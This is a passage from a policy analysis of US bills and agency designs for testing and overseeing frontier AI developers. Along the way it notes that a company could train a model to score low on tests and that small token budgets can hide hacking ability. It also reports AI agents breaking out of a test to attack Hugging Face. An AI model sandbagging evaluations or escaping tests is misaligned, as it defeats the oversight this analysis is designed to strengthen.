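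An embedded evaluator can watch training runs, hear employees' concerns, and ask for a longer test the day a score looks odd. But six evaluators at each of five developers would cost $9 million a year at the rate of $300,000 each used earlier. That is nearly all of the Center's present appropriation, and it excludes the cost of building tests. The Institute for Security and Technology makes the same point about the other plan, saying a required assessment would bind only in proportion to the Center's capacity. Evaluators at different companies would also need a common set of tests so that the five developers could be compared.

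Putting government staff inside a private company also raises a question under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches without a warrant. Courts make exceptions mainly for industries with a long history of close regulation, which AI lacks. Charlie Bullock sees Fourth Amendment problems even in a rival draft that would only give auditors access to information. Congress could reduce the legal risk by specifying what evaluators may see and letting a company contest a demand before a judge without delaying the rest of the test.

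#### Limits on the growth of capabilities

SAFE also goes further than any earlier bill in trying to control the pace of development. It would let the Center require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs", such as computing power, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the Center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace in September, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed.

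A limit on capabilities would be hard to enforce fairly, because measured growth depends on how many tokens a model can use per task. A company could respect a limit when tested at 2.5 million tokens and break it at 50 million. It could also train a model to score low. A limit on computing would be much easier to check, since evaluators could count chips and hours, but a company could speed up without breaking it by finding a more efficient training method. A limit on automated research would need the figures that Whitesides's bill would have the Center request, such as how much AI-written code people review. The Center could not set sensible limits until it had been monitoring for some time, which is a good reason to start collecting the figures first.

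The bill's emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

### MONITOR's approval before release

Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. Schiff argued in October that voluntary commitments can't last when companies face "too much profit motive" and a careful company falls behind its rivals, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Compulsory approval would address competition better than the profit motive. Every developer would need the same permission, so none would lose ground to an American competitor by waiting, but each would have an even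 stronger reason to influence the decision.

Requiring approval also means that if the regulator is short of staff and an official doesn't act, a model is held back under MONITOR, whereas it would go ahead under FRONTIER. Developers would therefore lobby for the regulator to have more staff, which would help it, but also for quicker and shallower reviews. The burden would fall first on the private verifiers, whose reports could delay or allow the release of a product worth billions. If developers choose and pay the verifiers, approval would make the conflict of interest considerably worse than under FRONTIER.

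### One release under three laws

Suppose that all three laws are fully in force and that a very large developer, Alder, finishes training a model on day 0. It plans to let its own engineers use the model from day 10 and to release it on day 60. Alder's tests, which used 2.5 million tokens per task, put the model safely below the company's threshold for hacking. With 50 million tokens, the model could take over a well-defended company network.

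| Day | Event | FRONTIER | SAFE | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Engineers start using the model to write code for its successor | Allowed | Evaluators must test it first | Probably allowed, since approval concerns release |
| 60 | Planned release | Goes ahead with a report by Alder on its own tests | Goes ahead if the model has met the standards | Waits until the regulator approves |
| 70 | A tester tries a larger token budget and finds the danger | The model has been public for ten days | Government evaluators could have tried this before day 10 | A verifier could have tried it before day 60 |

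Under FRONTIER, the IVO would have until day 77 to send a supplemental report to Alder and the under secretary. Alder would have to respond by day 84, the IVO would judge the response by day 91, and the under secretary would receive Alder's full answer by day 98, 38 days after the release. The process would be quicker if the IVO decided that the danger was imminent. It would then have to tell the secretary by day 73, and a provisional order could follow at once. An order would have little effect if Alder had already published the model's weights.

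SAFE gives the best chance of finding the problem early, but no law can make an evaluator use the larger budget on day 9. To do that, evaluators need computing power, time and the freedom to tell Alder that day 10 is too soon. MONITOR might reveal the problem before release, but by then the model could have spent 50 days writing its successor.

If the model is harmless, the bills rank differently. FRONTIER would cost Alder nothing at launch. Under MONITOR, if the decision took until day 90, Alder would lose a month of sales and foreign rivals would have time to catch up. SAFE would delay Alder's engineers as well as its customers, unless evaluators had already tested versions of the model during training, which embedded staff could do. This is another reason to embed evaluators in companies, and companies might come to prefer that to a review that starts only when they want to launch.

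### Which department should do it?

#### The National Security Agency

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. It would make Trump's voluntary 30-day review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA each covered model before release, and again after substantial changes, along with information on its training, safety tests and planned use. The agency would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological or radiological weapons, whereas the June order covers only hacking.

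The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. To launch on day 60, Alder would have to hand over its model by day 30. By day 90 it would have either a set of recommendations or the right to release. The deadline addresses the industry's fear of an endless review, but it would let a developer release a dangerous model if the NSA was too busy to finish in time.

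The NSA has the clearances and hacking expertise for such reviews, but much less expertise in pathogens or chemistry. A developer that disagreed with a recommendation would be arguing with an agency whose evidence is classified, and the public would see only that a launch was delayed. The Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, so civilians would have some control over which models the review covers.

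#### The Energy Department

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed putting the Energy Department in charge of testing instead. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the department start a testing program within 90 days and require developers to take part before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists an unusually wide range of risks that the tests would cover, including loss of control, "scheming behavior", threats to infrastructure, and damage to civil liberties and competition. Companies that refused to take part would face daily fines.

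The Energy Department could demand a model's code, training data and weights, which is deeper access than FRONTIER gives its under secretary. With the weights, testers could remove the safeguards instead of asking the developer for a special version. The department would also hold American AI companies' most valuable secrets in one place, which would attract foreign spies. It is better prepared than most agencies to protect such secrets, because its national laboratories design nuclear weapons and already guard similarly sensitive information. The laboratories' scientists also know far more about nuclear and biological dangers than Commerce officials do.

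The bill's weakness is that its definition of covered models would be hard to update. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. This would stop a secretary friendly to AI companies from loosening the definition alone, but the definition will probably be out of date within a few years.

#### Homeland Security

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Homeland Security Department order AI systems to be slowed or shut down. Developers would have to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and report incidents within 15 days. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but judging by Broadband Breakfast's account, it would probably not have covered that attack. The bill excludes incidents during structured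 testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others, while OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and used an unreleased model. This drafting error is easy to fix, but it shows why a power to stop models needs a monitor that can see unreleased ones.

#### Commerce

Commerce already has the Center, which works with all five leading developers and has several years of experience testing their models. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee again in January, would also have NIST, the department's standards agency, write the safety standards, with government and independent experts doing the testing, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A monitor would benefit more from NIST's practice of publishing its methods than from a secure building.

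The objection to Commerce is that its job is to promote American business, and its recent handling of a case involving Nvidia illustrates the concern. Lau and colleagues summarize New York Times reporting that department agents spent months investigating the data center company Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, though nothing has shown that they did. Under all three leading bills, the official who decides whether to halt a model would also be responsible for selling American technology abroad, and would face similar questions about those decisions.

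The Commerce Department is still the most practical host for the testing. A civilian office there could run the program and publish what it can, while the NSA and the national laboratories lend staff and classified facilities for the tests that need them. The case for letting Commerce stop a model is much weaker, and FRONTIER and SAFE would give that power to the secretary personally.

### The industry's objections, and the president's

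President Trump dismissed the companies' September calls for a slower pace, told his followers that the claim of AI destroying the world is a "hoax", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". But his own administration has restricted releases without a law. In August, five Democratic senators, including Schiff, wrote that these unpredictable restrictions push customers toward Chinese open models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They asked the administration to work with Congress on a statutory process that companies could plan around. A slow or arbitrary licensing office could drive customers away just as effectively, so the senators' argument supports fixed deadlines and published standards more than it supports any one bill.

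FRONTIER went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, calls fast for Congress on any subject. Some of its drafting shows the haste, including the missing budget. House Speaker Mike Johnson says that Congress can't rush AI legislation. That is an argument for hearings and amendments, and a new Congress will have time for both.

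The most serious objection concerns who would hold the emergency power. Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the draft, only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The draft expressly bars any other agency from suspending a model. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

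In the blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi accuses Anthropic of being more afraid of rules against itself than of having no rules for anyone. Bullock, whom the post quotes, calls the draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER, mainly in its rulemaking and its power to stop models. Bullock concedes that someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit those powers, because they are the easiest for a president hostile to one company to abuse.

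Anthropic's fear is well founded, given what happened to it in June, but if a judge has to act first against a model that is already breaking into networks, the response will be slow and poorly informed. It would make more sense to let an official act at once, but require a judge's approval, based on published test results, to continue beyond a week or two. The official would have much less time to act alone than FRONTIER's 45 days, and the monitor's findings would influence the judge's decision.

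Advocacy groups make the opposite objection, that the bills leave too much to the companies. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, and for mandatory independent audits. SAFE meets the first demand most clearly. FRONTIER requires audits but meets the first demand only partly, because developers write their own frameworks within federal minimum rules.

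### The states' objections

As Obernolte and Trahan introduced it, FRONTIER would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for independent audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. Their joint statement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), presents the bill as a single national framework. Companies would face one set of rules instead of different ones in California, New York and Illinois, whose frontier safety measures the bill targeted. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and decide which systems their own agencies buy.

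In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had already objected to the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act draft, warning that technology companies would "weaponize" it in court against state measures. One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill on frontier models died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that FRONTIER's July text would have barred the core of that bill too. The July text risked the worst outcome for states, which is a federal law that replaces their rules but has no staff to enforce the new ones.

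Trahan's November summary sides with the states by making federal rules a floor, so more protective state laws would survive and weaker ones would be overridden. MONITOR and SAFE would not override stronger state laws either. Industry still complains about conflicting rules, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the practical question of who decides whether a state law is more protective. For example, a state might require an audit every three months but let developers keep the results secret, while federal law requires one every six months and makes the results public. Each law would be stricter in one respect, and companies could litigate for years over which is more protective. Congress should therefore let states add requirements to the federal ones, and have the regulator accept one audit for both wherever they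 overlap.

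## Proposals for a standalone commission or a monitor inside Congress

Every bill described so far would put the overseer of AI developers inside an existing department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss at will. Some scholars and lawmakers want a new agency instead. For most of the past century, Congress could try to shield such an agency by limiting the president's power to dismiss its leaders. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that option for almost any agency that regulates private companies. A monitor that worked for Congress would be outside the president's control, but it would struggle to make developers hand over unreleased models.

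### Who wants a new agency

The fullest outline comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) proposed five members, including a chair, because a group deliberates more than a single head does. The commission could investigate developers, require regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders, and courts could review most of these decisions. It might also have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, in a classified version and a public one. A new agency would have few staff by then, so it could meet that deadline only by taking over the Center's testers and findings.

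Sunstein left open whether AI companies should pay for the commission. The history of bank supervision suggests they safely could if payment were mandatory and they had no other overseer to switch to.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for a body like the country's nuclear or energy regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission each have five members with fixed terms, so a body modeled on them would be much like Sunstein's commission.

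Ramzanali and Lenhart want a broader agency that would enforce rules on competition and data protection as well as safety testing, because AI models depend on cloud services, web data and app stores that a few large companies control. They argue that Washington has built up "regulatory debt" by stretching old laws to cover new technologies. They are probably right that these markets are connected, but an agency with all those duties would have to divide its money and attention among them. Congress has also avoided passing a general privacy law for half a century, so tying a monitor to the whole package could delay it for a long time.

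Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would go furthest. Her framework, which is not yet a bill, borrows from the chartering of national banks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). An AI company worth $1 billion or more, which includes every frontier developer, would need a charter from Congress to operate, renewed every ten years. A new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would approve smaller companies, check compliance and manage federal testing. High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

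Jayapal's plan comes closest to guaranteeing a monitor both money and access, because no AI company could operate without a charter. But Congress would vote on each big charter, which would invite intense lobbying by the company concerned. The framework also does not define "AI company". It would bar chartered companies from search and social media, and from owning both AI systems and AI infrastructure, so Google would have to break itself up. Few members of Congress are likely to vote for that soon.

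Two bills with names that might suggest an independent body would instead put AI oversight inside the executive branch. On September 29, the day of the White House Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board by unanimous consent. Developers would have had to give the board new models at least 45 days before release, but the board would have been part of the Commerce Department. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill by objecting, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Cruz thought it gave the board and the department too much authority and preferred a role for "independent judges". MeriTalk's *Barrett Introduces Bill to Create Federal AI Oversight Office* describes an October proposal by Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan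 Republican, for a Cabinet-level office to monitor AI. The Senate would confirm the office's head, who would work in the White House as the president's principal adviser on the subject.

### The White House's objection

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, advised Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It favored relying on existing regulators, which know their own industries, and on industry-led standards. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* supports that advice, arguing that light regulation is essential for the United States to keep its lead in AI. Cruz also describes AI development as an economic and ideological race with China.

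An agency that had to approve every model could slow American companies down, but that objection, like the one about nuclear licensing, is much weaker against a body that only tests and reports. In June 2026, officials also slowed two developers without any new agency, and both companies complained that the restrictions were excessive.

The administration's wording leaves room for a monitor, because a body that only tests makes no rules. The same document asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do. The White House has been less consistent than its March position suggests. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC* that the Great American AI Act draft, with its $100 million a year for the Center, would have seemed out of step with the administration before Trump's June order. In July, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles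 was reviewing a plan for an AI regulator under the SEC, according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026).

### How the Supreme Court ended removal protection

The Constitution explains how a president appoints senior officials but does not mention dismissing them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a postmaster, the Supreme Court held that presidents may dismiss the officials who carry out the law for them, and that Congress cannot require the Senate's consent.

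Nine years later the Court made a large exception in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The justices unanimously sided with the estate, reasoning that the FTC did not use the president's power because it mostly investigated and reported for Congress and heard cases for the courts. Congress later protected the members of dozens of boards and commissions in the same way, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the National Transportation Safety Board.

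The Supreme Court then narrowed the exception. *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned the body that inspects audit firms. The SEC could dismiss the board's members only for cause, and the justices assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court struck down the board members' protection because it gave them a second layer of protection from the president, but it left the board running. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it struck down the same kind of protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. After that, the safest remaining design was a commission with several members.

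In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He gave none of the reasons the law required and said only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues them in court, so the president must be free to dismiss the people who use that power. The majority said little remained of *Humphrey's Executor* and overruled what was left. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling overturned more than a century of practice and would cause "chaos" for agencies and lower courts.

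On the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that five justices upheld the governors' protection from removal without cause because the Fed follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation kept free of presidential control. The Fed is so far the only exception, and the ruling suggests that other agencies would need a founding-era predecessor to qualify.

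An AI monitor has no promising historical precedent. The nearest is probably the Mint Board, which Congress set up in 1792 to test the gold and silver in the nation's coins. The dissenters in *Slaughter* cited it as an early example of partial independence. The majority replied that most of the board's members were Cabinet secretaries, whom the president could dismiss at any time.

Sunstein's commission would write rules, fine companies and issue orders, so the president could almost certainly fire its members at will. If Congress wrote the usual protection against removal into the law anyway, the courts would probably strike down only that clause, as the Supreme Court did with the accounting board. The commission would then keep all its powers under a president who could dismiss every member, an arrangement Congress might never have chosen. A careful drafter would specify in the law which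 powers the commission should lose if the courts struck down the clause.

### What a commission could still offer

Congress still decides how an agency works. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several tools the ruling did not affect, including Senate confirmation, quorum rules, and supermajority voting requirements.

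Senate confirmation would be an improvement on the Center, whose directors took office and left in 2026 without a Senate vote. It would matter more for a commission than for an agency with a single head. A president can often put an acting official in charge of a single-headed agency, but the general law on vacancies does not allow acting members on commissions that run independent agencies. A president who removed a commission's members would therefore need the Senate to confirm their replacements.

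The Research Service warns that quorum and voting rules can leave an agency unable to act. Congress could make a monitor's publication automatic unless its members vote to withhold a result, so that a deadlocked commission would still publish. Suppose a commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to withhold a test result. The president's three members could not withhold a result without a vote from one of the other two. If the president dismissed those two, the remaining three would still be one vote short, and every result would come out on schedule. If the rule instead required four votes to publish, the same dismissals would prevent the commission from publishing anything.

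Fixed terms no longer protect officials from removal, but they still set an expectation of how long officials will serve. A president who ends a five-year term in its second year has to do so openly, and the Senate can ask the next nominee about the removal.

Congress might also be able to protect a lower-ranking official from dismissal. *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress may limit the dismissal of "inferior officers", who work under a department head or a commission, and older cases allowed such limits for some with narrow duties. A chief evaluator who signs the test reports but makes no policy might qualify. This would protect the person whose judgment matters most to the public, but it could be challenged in court.

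Sunstein suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for cause. He admits the promise would be unenforceable but thinks it could still be important. Recent experience is discouraging, since Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the nuclear commission three weeks after the White House said it would not remove anyone. A promise would also apply only to the president who made it, and a commission that opened in 2028 would be under a new president by late January 2029.

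A clear duty in the statute is more dependable than any of these, because courts can enforce it whoever runs the agency. Judges made the consumer bureau's acting head request its funding even though he opposed its work. If the law set a deadline, they could also order a commission to publish a result.

### A monitor that works for Congress

Roberts's opinion still allows Congress to create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as long as it does not force them on the president. The opinion also cites an earlier case that treated powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as helping lawmakers. Testing models and reporting the results fits that description well. The opinion is not entirely consistent, though, since another passage counts investigative powers among the "quintessentially executive" ones. The safest course would be to place the monitor in the legislative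 branch and give it no power to punish anyone.

Congress already has two such bodies with long records of reporting unwelcome findings to it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs and has a budget of roughly $800 million a year. The comptroller general, who runs it, serves a single 15-year term. The president nominates the comptroller general, usually from a list drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate confirms the choice. Only Congress can remove the comptroller general, by impeachment or by a joint resolution citing one of several specified reasons. No federal official discussed so far is better protected from dismissal. But the long term also gives the president who fills the post great influence. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, so a successor nominated by Trump could serve until about 2040.

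The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost. The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director for four years, but either chamber can dismiss the director by a simple resolution, so the office has weak formal protection. It has survived since 1975 partly because the law requires it to produce an estimate for nearly every bill a committee approves, and lawmakers need those estimates before they vote.

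#### The office Congress closed

The Office of Technology Assessment had better protection against partisanship than the Congressional Budget Office has, but Congress still closed it. In the 1960s, lawmakers who wanted advice on science had to rely on experts from the agencies that were asking them for money. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of advice, under a board of six senators and six representatives split evenly by party, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026).

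The office's early years went badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) recounts that by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and members had placed their own aides inside the office. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and a new director kept the office out of party fights. In 1984 the office refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defense. The Center had no comparable protection in 2026.

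Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 because, according to the Federation of American Scientists, too few members had ever used it. Its reports were trustworthy but often didn't meet members' immediate needs. The new Republican majority was also looking for savings and could cut Congress's own staff first. Congress should therefore write demand for an AI monitor's work into law, as it did for the budget office, for example by requiring a report on frontier models before committees write the annual defense bill.

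On October 29, 2026, five House members, including Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to revive the office as the Congressional Office of Technology. The old statute is still law, so the bill only has to amend it. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that the office would answer members' technical questions within 14 days, publish its assessments and watch for important trends. It could borrow experts from universities and industry for up to a year, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* adds that the bill doesn't specify an amount of funding, and that the most recent request was for $6 million. At the earlier figure of $300,000 per engineer, that would pay for 20 people.

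The revived office would assess technologies but would not test models, so it would not be a capability monitor. Congress could add testing to its duties, but it would also have to change the bill's staffing plan. An engineer on a year's leave from OpenAI would expect to return there, so a monitor staffed this way would not be independent of developers.

### What *Bowsher v. Synar* forbids

A 1985 law meant to force down the federal deficit had the comptroller general review deficit estimates each year and decide how much to cut from each program. The president then had to order exactly those cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court struck down this process by seven votes to two. The Court reasoned that the comptroller general worked for Congress because Congress could dismiss him, even though it had never dismissed one, and that someone who works for Congress may not carry out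 laws. The justices in *Slaughter* quoted *Bowsher* for the point that interpreting a law to implement it is "the very essence of 'execution'".

Applied to AI, the ruling would divide the work roughly as follows.

| Task | Could a congressional monitor do it? |
|---|---|
| Test a model and publish the score | Yes |
| Warn lawmakers and the public that a score has passed a threshold | Yes |
| Decide which companies must by law submit their models | No, because that applies the law to private companies |
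| Fine a company that refuses | No |
| Issue a score that legally forces the commerce secretary to halt a model | Probably not, because the 1985 law worked the same way |

The last row shows a limit on Congress's use of automatic triggers to keep officials from hesitating. A congressional body could safely trigger a public warning, but the decision to halt a model would have to remain with the executive branch.

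### Getting access to unreleased models

A congressional monitor that relied on voluntary agreements would depend on developers as much as the Center does. It would probably get access to fewer models, since companies have less to gain from cooperating with an office that has no authority over releases. Congress has several other ways to get access.

GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records, so it could ask for the Center's unpublished results and the logs behind them without approaching a developer. But those records would cover only what the Center had tested, and an administration could refuse to hand them over. GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for the records of his energy task force. A judge dismissed the case because the comptroller general had no standing to bring it, and GAO did not appeal.

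Federal contracts offer more leverage because most frontier developers want federal customers. GAO can already examine many contractors' records of their government work. Congress could go further and require any company that sells AI to the government to let congressional staff test its most capable models, including those it uses only in-house. A company could still avoid this testing by giving up its contracts, and might do so when it had the most to hide.

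Committees can also subpoena companies directly. Senator Ed Markey promised after the midterms that Democrats would "need to plant new forests" for their subpoenas, as Lau and colleagues report. Subpoenas work well for documents and witnesses, but nobody has established that one can compel a company to give testers weeks of access to an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. House subpoenas also lapse when each two-year Congress ends, and criminal penalties for defying one depend on the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

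The most direct route is a statute that requires developers to admit congressional testers. Congress can impose that duty, but after *Bowsher* and *Slaughter* it would have to leave it to the executive branch to seek fines, and an attorney general could decline to do so. But large companies seldom defy a clear legal duty in public, because their directors, insurers and investors object. The duty would therefore work better on established developers than on a secretive start-up.

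A congressional monitor would also need secure computers, staff with security clearances and substantial funding, much of which the executive branch already has. Congress could get most of the benefit without building a second set of laboratories if it gave an executive-branch testing body compulsory access to frontier models and required it to send GAO every result on the day the test finishes. GAO could then rerun a sample of the tests to check for leniency. A president could still dismiss the head of the testing body or stop future tests, but could not keep existing results from lawmakers.

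The incoming Democratic majority has not decided who in Congress would receive such results. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee of both chambers, lost the Democratic leadership race to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Schumer has not taken a position.

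## What it would take to have the body working by the end of 2028

President Trump's term ends three weeks after the end of 2028, so he could veto any law that creates an independent monitor in time. The Center already has testers and a place in the government, but it lacks a legal right to examine models and doesn't have enough money or staff for the work.

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three races still open, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Ending a filibuster, which blocks a Senate vote by prolonging debate, takes 60 votes, so Democrats need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would then need 31 House Republicans, about one in six,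 and 11 Republican senators, one in four. An AI bill that Trump actively opposed would probably not get that many Republican votes. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors across both parties in November, according to Crowell & Moring.

Trump sometimes signs bipartisan laws. On December 3, 2026, he signed a bill to speed up permits for energy projects and keep data centers from raising electricity bills. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* describes this as a rare case of him working with Democrats. It appears to be the bill that senators introduced in September and advanced 73 to 25 in November. If so, it became law about three months after it was introduced, because the president wanted it.

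### Four routes

A standalone law could give a monitor everything it needs, including compulsory access, but it would have to compete for time in Congress. House Democrats' agenda for their first 100 days, which end in mid-April 2027, is mainly about the cost of living, and they also plan many investigations. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has not ruled out a third impeachment of Trump, which would make Trump's signature harder to get. The fast-track budget procedure would let Democrats pass funding and fees with 51 Senate votes, but the Senate's rules would probably prevent them from using it to require AI companies to admit testers, and Trump could still veto the bill.

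The yearly defense bill is a better vehicle because Congress nearly always passes it. Trump vetoed the one for fiscal 2021, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021, the only override of his first term. That bill contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, from which FRONTIER takes its definition of AI. This year's bill was still unfinished in late November, and the AI proposals with the strongest backing from both parties' House leaders would restrict chip sales to China, as Lau and colleagues report. The next bill should become law around December 2027, and the one after that would come too late for the body to be working by the end of 2028.

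An appropriation could deliver money sooner. The government is running on a stopgap that expires on December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes a Republican appropriator who expects another lasting until February or March, and the White House is planning for one until March 31, according to *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (Akin, 2026). A stopgap normally holds agencies near the previous year's level, which for the Center is $10 million. *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (Akin, 2026) points out that the new Congress would then have to finish the 2027 spending bills while starting on those for 2028. Democrats would still need 60 Senate votes and Trump's signature, but he has a reason to sign because the government would otherwise shut down.

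The statement accompanying the current appropriation caps the Center's funding at $10 million but sets a minimum of $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, NIST, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST's own budget may shrink. *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) puts it at $1.85 billion, including $662 million for local projects chosen by members of Congress. A House panel proposed cutting the rest by about 14% for 2027, and Trump proposed cutting it by about 28%. Appropriators would have to add new money for the Center, because NIST would have little to spare.

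An executive order is the quickest route. The June order produced a testing framework by August. A new order could direct the Center to resume publishing, and might follow the Super Intelligence Force's report in February. It could even bind companies for a while. President Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. An executive order can't appropriate money, and the next president could abolish a monitor created by one within weeks of the deadline.

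### Counting back from December 31, 2028

The bills contain their own delays, which set the latest date on which each could become law and still take effect in time.

| Bill | Delay after signature | Latest signature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | About two years to the first verifiers' reports | January 1, 2027 |
| SAFE AI Act draft | 18 months for most provisions | June 30, 2027 |
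| H.R. 9363, which would write the Center into law | 180 days to define the systems it covers | July 4, 2028 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | 90 days to start the program | October 2, 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 90 days to issue rules | October 2, 2028 |

The FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets deadlines that could add up to two years between signature and the first verifier's report, even if the government licensed a verifier on the day the licensing rules came out. The under secretary has 180 days to write those rules, the largest developers must hire a verifier within a year of the first license, and the verifier must then report at least every six months. Developers and officials could move faster, but officials often miss such deadlines, particularly when they must publish a draft rule and consider public comments first.

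SAFE's deadline is the most important in the table because, of the three leading bills, only SAFE would clearly create a government monitor. The new Congress would have less than six months to pass it, with only 11 weeks left after the House Democrats' first 100 days. Shortening the delay to 12 months would move the deadline to the end of 2027, late enough for SAFE to pass as part of the next defense bill.

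The October dates are legally possible but of little practical use. Members of Congress will be campaigning in October 2028, and a program that opens in the last week of December won't have tested anything by the end of the year.

### How long earlier agencies took

| Body | From crisis to law | From signature to opening | Did it inherit staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
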